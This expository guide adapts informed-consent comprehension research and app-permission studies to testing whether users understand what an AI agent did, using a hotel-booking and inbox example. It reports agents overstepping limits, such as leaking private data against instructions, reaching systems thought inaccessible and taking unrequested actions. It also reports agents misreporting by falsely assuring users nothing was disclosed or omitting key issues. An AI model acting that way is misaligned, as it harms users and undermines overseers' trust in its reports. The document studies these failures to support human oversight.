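Teach-back avoids a weakness of multiple-choice tests. Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out that such tests measure recognition, because the right answer is already on the page. It adds that someone who guesses blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time. In teach-back, people have to produce the answer themselves, so the listener can hear mistakes that no test writer thought to include among the options. But unless someone decides beforehand what a restatement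 must contain, two listeners may disagree about whether the same patient has understood.

The evidence for teach-back in surgery is encouraging but thin. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* found few studies of it, but cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than other ways of informing patients before an operation. In a 2021 survey cited in the same review, only 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

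### The therapeutic misconception

A patient may correctly explain that a computer assigns a trial's treatments at random and that half the participants get a placebo, but still misunderstand how this applies to her. When the interviewer asks what she expects to receive, she may reply that her doctor will make sure she gets the drug.

In 1982, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues gave the name "therapeutic misconception" to the failure to distinguish research from treatment. They had interviewed psychiatric patients in trials that used random assignment and placebos. Many believed they had been given whatever medication was best for them personally, and some didn't know about the random assignment at all. A doctor in ordinary care chooses a treatment for the patient's sake, but a trial's protocol may fix the dose, forbid other medicines and require extra tests that do nothing for the patient.

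The Boston patients' answers show how someone can know a fact without seeing what follows from it. Of the 53 people in randomised trials, 48 knew that chance decided their treatment. There would be little reason to run a trial if doctors already knew which treatment was best, but 29% of the whole sample agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

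A test for the misconception needs a correct answer, and experts have disagreed about what it is. Henderson and colleagues describe a workshop where consent researchers discussed a question about whom a trial is meant to help. Everyone rejected the answer "only the patients enrolled in it". Some thought the correct answer was only future patients, because the purpose of research is to produce knowledge. Others preferred "both", because giving someone an experimental drug can also be a reasonable way to treat them. Clinicians also disagreed. When 61 of those who had enrolled the Boston patients answered the QuIC themselves, only 28 agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to help future patients.

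Henderson and colleagues defined the therapeutic misconception more narrowly, as failing to understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce generalisable knowledge. Under this definition, hoping to benefit doesn't count as a misconception. This makes the answer key easier to defend and allows items such as "Every procedure in the study is designed only to help the patients in it", which a participant should reject.

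A patient can also understand the purpose of a trial but get the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* follows the bioethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady in calling this therapeutic misestimation, and gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a new treatment will damage the nerves in the fingertips. The mistake could end the violinist's career, but it would matter less for many other patients. The importance of a test item can therefore depend on who is answering it.

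### What trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies, published up to October 2013, of trial participants or of parents and guardians who had consented for them. Some studies covered several groups, so there were 135 sets of results. The table shows some of the pooled percentages with their 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

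| What participants understood or could do | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| They had no therapeutic misconception | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| They could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
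| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Random assignment | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

About a quarter of participants did not know that they could leave, or did not realise that they were in a study. Participants understood their rights better than the research methods, and more seemed to understand that a trial had risks than could name one. The comparison about risks is rough because the two figures come from different studies and their intervals overlap. Results also varied widely between studies on every element of consent, so the pooled percentages are poor predictors of understanding in any particular trial.

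The form of the question affects the score. Participants who answered open-ended questions were less likely to show that they understood the study's purpose, its voluntary nature or their freedom to withdraw, and less likely to name a risk. Tam and colleagues think that closed questions may overestimate understanding, because people can choose from a few answers without thinking the matter through. Open questions could also underestimate it for people who know more than they can put into words. Participants were also less likely to understand confidentiality or name a risk the longer researchers waited to test them.

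Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement over 30 years in participants' understanding of any element of informed consent, despite many attempts to improve the consent process. They suggest that participants may already have understood as much as they were going to, trials may have become harder to explain, investigators may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have been too weak to detect a gain.

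More recent work supports these findings but doesn't update the averages. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed studies of patients' comprehension and again found it limited. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, a 2024 study from western Ethiopia, found that 75% of participants in a malnutrition survey understood its benefits, but only 26.3% knew it was research and 27% knew they could withdraw. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study from Romania, found that patients' impressions of their own comprehension differed from their measured comprehension, as in Boston 25 years earlier. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews measured different things, including comprehension, voluntariness and whether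 people's choices matched their values. The newest review it covers dates from 2021.

### What improves understanding

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions tested in randomised trials. These included videos and other multimedia, improved consent forms, longer discussions, and quizzes with feedback. Tam and colleagues cite meta-analytic evidence that improved forms and longer discussions led to significant gains in understanding, while multimedia did not.

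*The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, in which people who received more information were generally more aware that they were taking part in research and could withdraw. The review also suggested that there is a best amount of detail about side effects, beyond which patients become overburdened.

*Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process* (Campbell, Susser and colleagues, 2017) describes a genetics study in South Africa that used a Xhosa version of the UBACC to recruit 528 people with schizophrenia and 528 without it. A nurse explained the study, asked the ten questions, corrected any wrong answers and asked the missed questions again. Anyone scoring below 14.5 out of 20 needed more explanation.

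| | Below 14.5 at first | Below 14.5 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| People with schizophrenia | 55% | 7% |
| People without schizophrenia | 33% | 2.5% |

Everyone passed after up to two more rounds. Without correction, 462 of the 1,056 people would have been left out of the study, though nearly all of them could understand it within half an hour.

The gains probably overstate how much people learned. The nurses repeated the same questions a few minutes after giving the answers, so some participants may have remembered what to say without understanding it any better. The nurses also repeated only the questions participants had missed, so scores could hardly fall. Nobody tested the participants again a week later, when they might have forgotten the corrections.

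Scores also depended on which nurse gave the explanation. Campbell and colleagues compared the nurse whose participants scored lowest with the other four. After adjusting for education, diagnosis and other differences, they found that the other nurses' participants initially scored between 1.6 and 3.4 points higher. Participants with secondary education scored about 1.4 points higher than those with primary education. The study can't separate how well a nurse explained from how generously that nurse marked, but either would affect who passed.

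Another scoring scheme reflects how much help people needed. In *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, a trial of a digital tool for people with intellectual disability, participants who got a question wrong went back to the relevant information and tried again. Participants earned two points for a right answer on the first attempt, one for a right answer on the second, and none if they were wrong both times.

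### Where to set a pass mark

Campbell and colleagues took their pass mark from Jeste and colleagues' original work on the UBACC. *Promoting successful participation* gives scores above 14.5 a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 100% for identifying people capable of consenting, meaning that 89% of the people who had that capacity passed and nobody who lacked it did. But Jeste and colleagues describe the specificity only as acceptable, and they tested 157 people on one simulated trial, so the 100% figure is unlikely to hold everywhere.

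Other researchers apply the same test differently. *SUCCEED Africa*, a protocol for a study of people with psychosis in four countries, treats a score of 11 or below as a sign that the person can't consent, but requires the researcher to use judgement about anyone who scores higher. In *Feasibility of conducting a pilot randomized control trial of a psycho-education intervention*, a Ugandan protocol, people who score below 14.5 three times can't join at that point but may come back within a week. The MacCAT-CR has no pass mark, and assessors use the scores to inform their judgement.

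Someone can pass a test scored by its total and still have serious gaps in understanding. A person who earns no points on two of the UBACC's ten questions and full points on the rest scores 16 and passes, even if the missed questions are the ones about risks and about whether taking part is voluntary. If some facts are essential, testers need to require the right answer to each of them as well as a minimum total.

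### Applying the tests to the hotel and the inbox

In the hotel case, a tester who has identified the six material actions in the log can borrow a good deal from consent research, starting with a separate test item for each fact. If each action is worth two points, a user who knows everything about five of them and nothing about the calendar scores 10 out of 12, or 83%. By the UBACC's pass mark of 72.5%, that user would pass without knowing that the booking site can still read their calendar.

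Teach-back would come before these items, so that their wording doesn't give away the answers. The tester could ask the user to explain what the agent did with the inbox. A user who says "It got rid of the newsletters" has fairly restated the closing message but left out the two receipts, the 23 unsubscribed lists and the dinner.

Questions that test appreciation need to be about the user's own situation. A user may correctly say that the room is non-refundable, but then tell the tester that if the conference moved online, they would cancel and get the money back. Like the patient who expects her doctor to get her the drug, this user knows the rule but doesn't apply it to their own situation.

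The tester would then explain that cancelling won't bring a refund and check whether the user has understood. Repeating the original question would risk the same weakness as Campbell and colleagues' retest, so it is better to ask a new one, such as what the trip would cost if the user fell ill. The tester should keep the first answer as a separate score, because it shows what the user knew before getting any help. The criteria for passing, including any facts the user must get right, should be set before the answers come in.

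### Why an agent's run is harder to test

A trial participant consents to a plan that already exists. The protocol typically sets the doses and schedule, so the investigators can write the comprehension questions and their answers before they meet any patients. An agent, however, chooses most of its actions after the user has stopped giving instructions. For example, no one could have asked the user beforehand whether they understood that the agent would accept a dinner invitation, because nobody had any reason to expect it.

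Unexpected things happen in trials too, and *Evolution of informed consent in research* treats consent as a conversation that continues until the study ends, with participants free to reconsider at any time. But researchers who change a trial can explain the change before it affects the participant, while an agent's user may not learn what the agent did until the run is over.

Campbell's nurses corrected people who could still refuse to take part, whereas correcting a user after an agent's run can only help them undo what is still reversible.

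It also changes what a wrong answer means. A consent form is supposed to contain all the facts the test covers, although a low score can still mean that the clinician explained them badly. Nobody observed the consent discussions in Boston, so the researchers couldn't tell whether patients had forgotten facts or never heard them. With the agent, it is often clear that the user couldn't have learned a fact from the summary. The closing message didn't mention the saved card, so a user who doesn't know about it hasn't misunderstood the message. The tester has to record what the agent reported as well as what it did, to distinguish the agent's omissions from the user's mistakes.

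Investigators can use one set of questions for everyone in a trial, as Campbell and colleagues did with more than a thousand people, but each run of an agent needs its own. It is still unknown whether two question writers would produce equivalent tests, and that problem arises with every run. A 20-minute interview is also hard to justify for a hotel booking, and someone who delegates several tasks a day won't sit through even a five-minute test after each one. Before the run, the only fixed thing to ask about is what the agent is allowed to do, which is what permission screens show.

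## Testing whether users know what their agent can do

A permission screen records what a user has agreed to let an agent do. In the hotel case, it might list access to the inbox, with the option to confirm each outgoing message switched off. A user who sees this might answer yes to "Can it send email without asking first?" and mean that the settings allow it, that the agent would succeed if it tried, or that it probably would try. The user can be right about one of these and wrong about the other two, so a tester has to ask about each separately.

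### Permission, ability and tendency

Permission is what the settings allow the agent to do. Ability is what the agent can technically do with the access it has, whether or not anyone meant it to. Tendency is how often the agent does something when it has the chance.

| Fact | Question from the hotel case | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Do your settings let the agent send email without asking you? | The permission settings |
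| Ability | With the access it has now, could the agent permanently delete what is in the trash? | A demonstration on a copy of the account |
| Tendency | If the agent finds a dinner invitation while clearing out newsletters, in how many of 20 runs would it accept without asking? | The frequency over repeated runs |

An agent may have permission to book on any hotel site and still fail on one that blocks automated visitors. Another may be able to answer every message in an inbox but never answer any. If the hotel user had typed "don't reply to anyone", that might have changed what the agent tended to do, but the agent would still have been able to send email.

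A user's instructions can be a poor guide to what an agent tends to do. *AgentTell* (2026) reports experiments in which browser agents saw private information on one website and then did a task on another. The user had forbidden them to disclose the information, and the task didn't require them to. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the route that matched it in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed the affiliation. In 18.1% of sessions, the agents noted in their memory that they must not share the information, and in 56.7% of those sessions they revealed it anyway.

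An agent can also surprise its user without exceeding its permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they work with. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files. Both users could have described the settings correctly and still wrongly answered a question about what the agent tends to do.

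Ability is the hardest of the three to establish. One success proves that an agent can do something, but a failed attempt proves little because another approach might work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that systems built on language models have capabilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, and that these are unreliable.

### What phone and browser users knew

Researchers tested people's knowledge of software permissions long before there were AI agents. In 2011, Android phones showed a list of permissions before each app was installed. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users, showing each of them three permission warnings chosen at random from 11. For each warning, the survey asked them to tick everything that an app with that permission could do. Of the 302 who answered all three questions, eight got all three right, and the average score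 was 21%.

An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, though 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. Many wrong answers overstated what a permission allowed. For instance, the permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 31.8% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 35.3% knew that it let the app place calls.

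Felt and colleagues also interviewed 25 people about an app they had recently used on their own phones. On average, participants correctly explained 39% of their app's permissions. The researchers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. If anyone was unsure what this meant, the researchers explained that they were asking whether the app could do this, not whether it did. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

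Most of the errors came from people whose app did not have the permission. Eleven of these 21 participants thought it could send texts anyway, often because they assumed that another permission, such as internet access, allowed it. One of them had done some Android development but didn't know whether texting needed its own permission. Felt and colleagues concluded that people cannot reason about an absent permission unless they know what other permissions exist. Android had 134 at the time. Another participant knew that her app sent texts, because she had used it to send them, but believed it would always need her approval. A user could easily make the same mistake about an agent that sends email.

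Android later began asking for permission while people were using an app, which gives them more context for the request. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, ran two online surveys with 1,559 people in total. In the comprehension survey, they showed respondents the request dialogs and asked what an app could do after the user agreed. Only 6.1% correctly worked out the scope of the permissions. One dialog asked to let an app "make and manage phone calls", but agreeing also gave the app the phone's unique ID. Understanding was clearly still poor, though we can't tell from the scores whether it had improved since 2011, because the questions were different.

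Browser extensions are closer to agents, because many of them can read and change whatever page the user has open. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) asked 353 people about ten scenarios. In one, an extension reads usernames and passwords and stores them on an external server. Chrome describes the permission that allows this as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". Respondents mostly knew about the useful features of their own extensions but knew little about what else the same access allowed. They also seemed to judge how likely a scenario was by how intrusive it would be.

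These tests used a general answer key, but what an agent may do depends on each user's own settings. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing people's memories with their real accounts. Of 432 Google users, 52% remembered giving at least one outside app access to their account. The researchers then checked the accounts of 214 participants who returned, and found that 67% had authorised at least one app. Because the two groups differ in size, the 15-point gap is only a rough measure of forgetting. The design would suit the hotel case, because the user could name every service they think can read the calendar and then open the account page to check.

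### What studies of agent users have measured

In recent work on AI agents, researchers have rarely asked users what their own agent could do and then scored the answers against its settings. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described here measured confidence, preferences or beliefs instead.

The closest study on permissions is by Salerno and colleagues, who followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 41 respondents must have given both answers. The researchers did not test anyone's understanding, and they caution that people usually overestimate their own. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described their understanding as partial or absent. Survey respondents were volunteers, many of them from online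 communities about software and agents, and probably knew more than most users do.

Other work records what people would allow. In the study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 203 American participants imagined a personal assistant in 2049 and chose for each request between always sharing, never sharing and being asked again, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data. The 2025 paper found that participants often over-shared, though they were mostly cautious with sensitive data, and that fewer gave the agent standing permission to share when it made mistakes. These choices don't measure comprehension, because someone might choose "always share" with or without understanding the consequences.

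Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Here too, the approvals alone can't show whether people misunderstood the requests, stopped reading them or didn't mind.

The largest study of what users believe their assistant can do looks at chatbots and infers those beliefs from what people typed. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python. The assistant could not browse the web, run code, open files or remember earlier sessions. In 450 conversations, about 4%, the user wrote something that presupposed an ability it lacked, for example by pasting in a web address and asking for the data there. This isn't an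 error rate, because most users never had occasion to reveal a false belief, and some who made impossible requests may have been trying them to see what would happen. The logs date from April 2023 to May 2024, and many assistants have since gained these abilities.

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from conversations and uses them in later ones. Participants gave conflicting accounts of how it works. Some thought the system forgot everything when a conversation ended, others that it absorbed their chats into its training data, and others that it summarised or selected information to keep. Many didn't know. Some participants acted on these beliefs by opening a new chat to get rid of an earlier instruction, which may not work if the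 feature has stored it.

A test item about memory has to specify the kind of memory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the model's weights, which stay fixed during use, from the text in the current conversation and from records the product keeps outside the model. "The agent remembers my card number" is ambiguous because the number could be in the product's records but not in the weights. A better statement would be "If I start a new task tomorrow, the agent can look up the card number I gave it today."

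### True-or-false statements about powers

The simplest way to test such beliefs is to ask users to mark statements as true, false or "don't know". Like the closed items in consent questionnaires, these are quick to answer and easy to guess. For the hotel case, a tester might write:

- My settings let the agent send email without asking me. (True)
- The agent can pay on the hotel's site only if I type in my card number. (False, because the site has saved the card)
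- The booking site's access to my calendar ended when the agent finished. (False)

If a test lists only things the agent can do, a user who thinks it can do anything would get full marks. False statements would expose this mistake, but they are harder to write. To establish that the agent cannot empty the trash, for example, the tester would have to prove that it has no way to do so. Statements about whether something needs approval, or whether access has ended, are safer because the tester can check them in the settings.

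Some statements should cover combinations of powers. In the Android interviews, one participant reasoned that an app could combine its access to personal information, phone calls and the network to send a text message. This was wrong, because Android required a separate permission for texting, but the same kind of reasoning is often right for an agent. Read-only access alone carries less risk than other kinds, and 98.1% of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions were more willing to grant it. But the agents in *AgentTell* disclosed what they had read on one site through what they did on another. A user could correctly answer separate questions about reading email and filling in web forms without realising that the agent can copy the contents of an email into a form.

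### Asking users to predict what the agent would do

True-or-false statements work poorly for tendencies, because "the agent accepts invitations" may be true in some runs and false in others. A tester can instead describe a situation, ask users what the agent would do, and then run the agent to check their answers.

Research on phones offers a precedent. Cao (2020), in *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors*, recruited 1,780 people in ten countries and calculated how accurate their expectations were about which permissions apps would request. Accurate expectations may also be useful in practice. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study of a cooperative game in which players who estimated an AI partner's abilities more accurately won more often.

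A prediction item for the hotel case might read as follows:

> The agent is clearing newsletters out of your inbox. It opens a message from a colleague who invites you to dinner during the conference and wants an answer tonight. You are free, and you have told the agent nothing about invitations. In how many of 20 runs would the agent leave the message alone, ask you, accept or decline?

The tester collects the answers and then runs the agent 20 times on a simulated inbox, with the same settings and model version. The inbox has to be simulated because a real colleague might otherwise receive several acceptances. The tester also has to reset it before every run, or the agent may find that it has already replied.

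Suppose that in 20 runs the agent leaves the message alone 11 times, accepts six times and asks three times. One user predicted one acceptance and another predicted six. A single run would have had a 70% chance of showing no acceptance, which would have made the first user look better informed. Comparing predictions with the frequency across all 20 runs avoids this mistake.

Twenty runs still give only a rough frequency. Six acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52% (a 95% confidence interval), so the tester can't mark a user wrong for predicting four. With 30 acceptances in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 22% to 40%. Rare actions need even more runs. If the agent does something once in 50 runs on average, there is a two-in-three chance that it won't happen in 20.

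Asking users to predict a number of runs also shows whether they realise that the agent's behaviour varies between runs. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't study this in their logs because few people repeated the same prompt, but they cite research in which users of a tool-using assistant commonly expected it to follow rigid rules. A user who believed this would predict either 0 or 20 acceptances.

One weakness of the item is that mentioning an invitation suggests the agent will do something with it. Testers can mix in situations where the agent usually does nothing remarkable. They can also ask the same questions of people who have never used the agent. If these people predict as well as the users do, the users' scores reflect common sense more than knowledge of their agent.

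### When the answer key is wrong

A user can disagree with the answer key and be right. In one question, Felt and colleagues asked about Android's camera permission, which controls whether an app can take new photos and videos. The choices included taking pictures at any time and deleting pictures taken by other apps. The researchers later discovered that every app could view and edit the photo library without permission. All four choices were therefore correct, but only seven of 72 respondents had ticked them all. Respondents who ticked only the choices about taking pictures had accurately described what the permission controls, but not everything the app could do.

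An answer key can also go out of date. When Android started asking for permissions during use, apps built for older versions still received all their permissions at installation. Shen and colleagues found at least one such app on 61.8% of the 4,636 phones they examined. Of 180 Android users they surveyed, 38.3% wrongly expected these apps to ask during use. A tester who knew only the new rule would have marked this wrong answer correct and the right answer incorrect. Agents change faster than phones did, so each answer in the key needs a date and an agent version.

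Whether "no" is the right answer can depend on whether the question includes what an extension can do with help from other software or the user. Three of Kariryaa and colleagues' scenarios, such as restarting the computer, were beyond what a browser extension can do by itself. But some extensions work with a program installed on the computer and can use its powers too. The researchers therefore note that all ten scenarios are possible "in an absolute sense", although some need further action by the user.

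The agent's own account is not a reliable answer key for scoring users. In 34.5% of the sessions in which *AgentTell*'s agents leaked information, their final response falsely assured the user that they had disclosed nothing personal. O'Brien and colleagues found that when users assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked, it explicitly refused in only a minority of conversations and sometimes pretended to comply. The researchers instead took the correct answers from the service's published code, which showed that the service passed no tools to the model.

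Even developers can be wrong about how their own systems are configured. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents under test had reached outside systems that the developers believed the agents couldn't access. An answer key based on the developers' beliefs would have marked "It can reach outside systems" as false.

Testers can reduce the risk by checking important answers against the settings and then having the agent attempt the action on a test account. If the agent manages something the settings forbid, the key should record both that the action isn't permitted and that the agent can do it. Testers should also recheck any item that many users get "wrong" in the same way, and keep users' original answers so they can be marked again.

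An error in the answer key does more harm if the tester then corrects the user. A user who rightly suspects that the booking site can still read the calendar may hear from the tester that its access has ended, and then see no reason to revoke it.

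## Writing questions and an answer key for an agent's run

A test of what users know about a finished run needs an answer key, questions, a comparison group and scoring rules. The test for the hotel and the inbox is this reference's own adaptation of methods from military exercises, firefighting, drone supervision and software engineering. Nobody has yet tried it on people who use agents.

### Finding out what the agent did

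The agent's own summary is the easiest source for an answer key, but it's unreliable. "Hotel booked, inbox clean" omits the non-refundable rate and the other five material actions. A summary can also be false, like the assurances agents gave in *AgentTell* after leaking information.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes five research tasks in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did not disclose the issue that the user most needed to check. In one of them, examples reserved for testing a model were also in its training data, which inflated the model's score. The researchers picked these cases to demonstrate a review tool, so they don't show how often agents fail to disclose such issues.

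The agent's log is better evidence than its summary, but a line in the log may record only an attempt. In its instructions for labelling decisions, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* treats a tool call, a command the agent sends to a browser or other tool, only as an attempt until a successful result confirms the action. Even a successful result can mislead. In another of the five Codex cases, the checks of a connection to an outside service passed because the program reused stored responses and never contacted the service.

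The tester needs to check the accounts and files directly, preferably by copying their state before and after the run and comparing the copies.

| Material action | Where the tester looks | What the log might leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable booking | The hotel's confirmation, its rate conditions and the card statement | Whether the payment went through |
| Saved card | The payment page of the hotel account | Whether the site kept the card after the purchase |
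| Dinner invitation | The sent folder | Whether the email went out or stayed a draft |
| 23 mailing lists | The lists' subscription pages, or the next few weeks of mail | Whether the publishers acted on the requests |
| 410 messages in the trash | The trash, compared with the earlier copy of the inbox | Which messages were receipts |
| Calendar access | The calendar's list of connected services | How much of the calendar the booking site can read |

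The tester still needs the log to establish who made each change, because the user or another program may have altered the same account during the run. Some disclosures leave no trace in the user's accounts. If the agent typed a phone number into a second hotel's form and then abandoned the booking, only a record of the browser session would show it. If the log and an account show different outcomes, the key should use the one in the account. If the tester can't determine what happened, the test should leave that action out.

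### Choosing the material actions

Comparing the two copies removes most of the 140 steps, since searches and page loads change nothing. The tester then groups the steps that led to a single change, so that choosing a rate, filling in the form and paying count as one booking. This leaves a short list of changes, to which the tester adds any disclosures found in the log. The tester then checks whether each item cost money, disclosed data, bound the user or is hard to undo.

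Testers could reasonably disagree about how to apply these criteria, for example about whether 23 mailing lists belong in the same key as a payment. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that includes a method for making such judgements. The benchmark's FeedbackTrace part consists of 100 real sessions in which people worked with an agent on Python software. In every session, the user later objected to something the agent had done, by correcting it, rejecting its approach, reporting a failure or revising a requirement.

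The researchers traced each objection back to the decision that caused it. They then wrote a three-sentence label stating what the agent decided, what effect this had, and what the user should confirm. They had to support every factual claim in the label with one or two pieces of evidence from before the objection. For the dinner, a label might read: "The agent accepted an invitation. This commits the user's evening and leads the host to expect a guest. The user should confirm whether to attend."

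Each label also has one of two grades. "Must disclose" covers decisions that break an explicit instruction, change what the task means, or risk substantial rework, and decisions the user would probably have made differently. "Worth disclosing" covers choices that are less risky and easier to revise but still affect things like cost or quality. The non-refundable booking is probably a "must disclose" because many people would have picked another rate, while unsubscribing from newsletters is probably "worth disclosing" because the user can sign up again.

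Two people reviewed the labels independently and agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. This suggests that people can agree about which decisions a user should check, but the reviewers had the user's objection to guide them. Selecting the material actions from 140 steps without an objection is harder, so two people should do it separately and discuss any differences before the test.

Labels based on objections also miss whatever users never notice. The two receipts would enter such a key only after somebody tried to file the expense claim. FeedbackTrace also includes only sessions with one qualifying decision, while the hotel run has six. User feedback is therefore most useful for learning what kinds of decision people object to over many runs. Comparing the accounts is still necessary to find the decisions that feedback misses.

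A language model can help draft the key, but a person should check it. Models drafted the FeedbackTrace labels, and the human reviewers kept the model's choice of evidence in 64 of the 100 sessions and its grade in 75. The researchers also asked eight models to find the decisions without seeing the objections. At best, a model cited at least one piece of the correct evidence in 61 sessions. Three of the models, working from the unprocessed record, averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or set it low, so the models might do better at higher settings.

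When the accounts are simulated, the tester can also plant a problem for users to find. Another part of AgentMonBench, SilentSwap, contains 500 small changes to working programs. Each makes a program depart from its documentation but still pass its existing tests. The researchers confirmed every change with a special test that passed on the original program and failed on the changed one. For the hotel run, a tester could put a receipt that looks like a newsletter in the inbox and check afterwards whether the agent threw it away. The tester then knows where to look and can give many users the same silent defect.

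### Writing the statements

As with teach-back, users first describe in their own words everything the agent did that they would want to know about. They then mark statements as true or false.

McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, developed this format for the defence company BAE Systems. People mark each statement as true or false and then rate their confidence. He used it in a multinational exercise about a fictional crisis, in which 58 players in five countries answered five statements every two hours. Half of the statements were false, and he found that people could often spot a false statement written by simply negating a true one. For example, a user who reads "The agent did not save your card" may suspect that it did.

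Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, describe a later version of the method and always phrase statements positively. If a pilot needs to know the plane's height to within 50 metres, they suggest a false statement that is 51 metres out. By the same reasoning, a user doesn't need to know that the agent moved exactly 410 messages, so "The agent moved 400 messages to the trash" would be a trick question. "The agent moved about 40 messages to the trash" is a fair false statement, because someone who believed it would misjudge how much there is to check.

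The best false statements describe something an agent given this task might well have done. The tester has to confirm from the accounts and the log that it didn't. The 20 statements below follow these rules. They cover the same facts at all three levels of situation awareness, as Smith and colleagues did with the fuel tanks in their simulator.

| Level | Statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent booked a room at a non-refundable rate. | True |
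| 1 | The agent saved your payment card on the hotel's site. | True |
| 1 | The agent sent an email accepting a dinner invitation. | True |
| 1 | The agent moved two receipts to the trash. | True |
| 1 | The agent put the hotel stay in your calendar. | False |
| 1 | The agent asked the hotel for a late check-in. | False |
| 1 | The agent set up a filter for future newsletters. | False |
| 1 | The agent forwarded the booking confirmation to your employer. | False |
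| 2 | Cancelling the room tomorrow would cost you its full price. | True |
| 2 | Somebody expects you at a dinner during the conference. | True |
| 2 | The trash holds something you need for an expense claim. | True |
| 2 | You still have to pay for the room. | False |
| 2 | You can change the dates of your stay for free. | False |
| 2 | The booking site can see only the dates of your stay in your calendar. | False |
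| 3 | If you do nothing, the mail service will delete the messages in the trash for good. | True |
| 3 | The booking site will be able to see an appointment you add next week. | True |
| 3 | Your next booking on the hotel's site can go through without anyone typing a card number. | True |
| 3 | Next month's issues of the newsletters will arrive as usual. | False |
| 3 | The booking site will lose access to your calendar when your stay ends. | False |
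| 3 | The hotel will refund you if the organisers cancel the conference. | False |

Several answers depend on conditions that the tester has to look up, such as the hotel's policy on changing dates and the mail service's rule for emptying the trash. The statements also overlap. Three of them connect the booking site with the calendar, so an attentive reader will suspect that the two are connected. Showing the statements one at a time, in random order, without letting the reader go back, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

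Before using a statement, McGuinness had a specialist judge whether its content mattered to the operation, and a colleague checked that non-native speakers would understand it. He also had people who knew nothing about the scenario judge from the wording alone whether the statement was likely to be true. If the wording gave them a clue, he rewrote it.

### How much people can guess from the instruction

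Unlike McGuinness's outside judges, who knew nothing about the situation, an agent's user knows what they asked for. Anyone who has booked a hotel online can guess that the agent paid for the room, so a score above 50% on true-or-false statements may reflect ordinary expectations about hotels and newsletters.

To measure how much users could guess from the instruction alone, the tester gives only that instruction to a control group of similar people. They are told that an agent has carried it out, and they answer the same 20 statements. Suppose the control group averages 60% and the real users average 75%. The users then scored 15 percentage points more than the instruction alone would have let them, which is a little over a third of the 40 points available above the control group's average. Comparing the users with random guessing, which averages 50%, would have put their lead at 25 points.

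Results for single statements are also useful. If nearly everyone in the control group knows that the room is already paid for, the tester can't use that statement to tell whether users learned anything from the run. The tester may still keep it to check that a user knows an essential fact.

When most people get a statement wrong, the tester should drop it only after finding a fault in its wording or its answer. When Edgar and colleagues tested 35 firefighters on a simulated factory fire, only about 10% answered correctly on the statement "There was only a small amount of storage". Guessing would have produced 50%, so they concluded that the wording was faulty and dropped the statement. Dropping every such statement from a test about an agent could remove the most important items. Most people would probably reject "The agent moved two receipts to the trash", since nobody had asked for that,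 and the low score would correctly reflect that they didn't know what the agent had done.

Some of the users' lead over the control group will come from knowing their own habits, their colleagues and which emails they were expecting. To account for this knowledge, a better baseline is a group of real users who were away during the run and haven't yet read the summary.

### Asking from memory, with the log, or a day later

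The same statements can measure different things, depending on when the tester asks and what users may look at.

| When and how | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
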